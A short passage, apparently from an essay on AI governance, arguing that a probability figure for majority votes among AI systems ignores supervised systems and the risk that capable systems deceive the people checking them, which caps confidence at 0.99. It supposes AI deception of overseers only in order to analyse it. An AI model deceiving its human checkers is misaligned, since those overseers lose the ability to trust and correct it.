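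That figure still assumes that voters get easy questions right, so it doesn't address the worry about supervised systems. It also relies on checks by people whom systems good enough to be worth handing a country to could deceive. An observer who still put the chance of capture at 1% after every check could not put the probability that the majority is right above 0.99, even if she were certain that the question had become easy.
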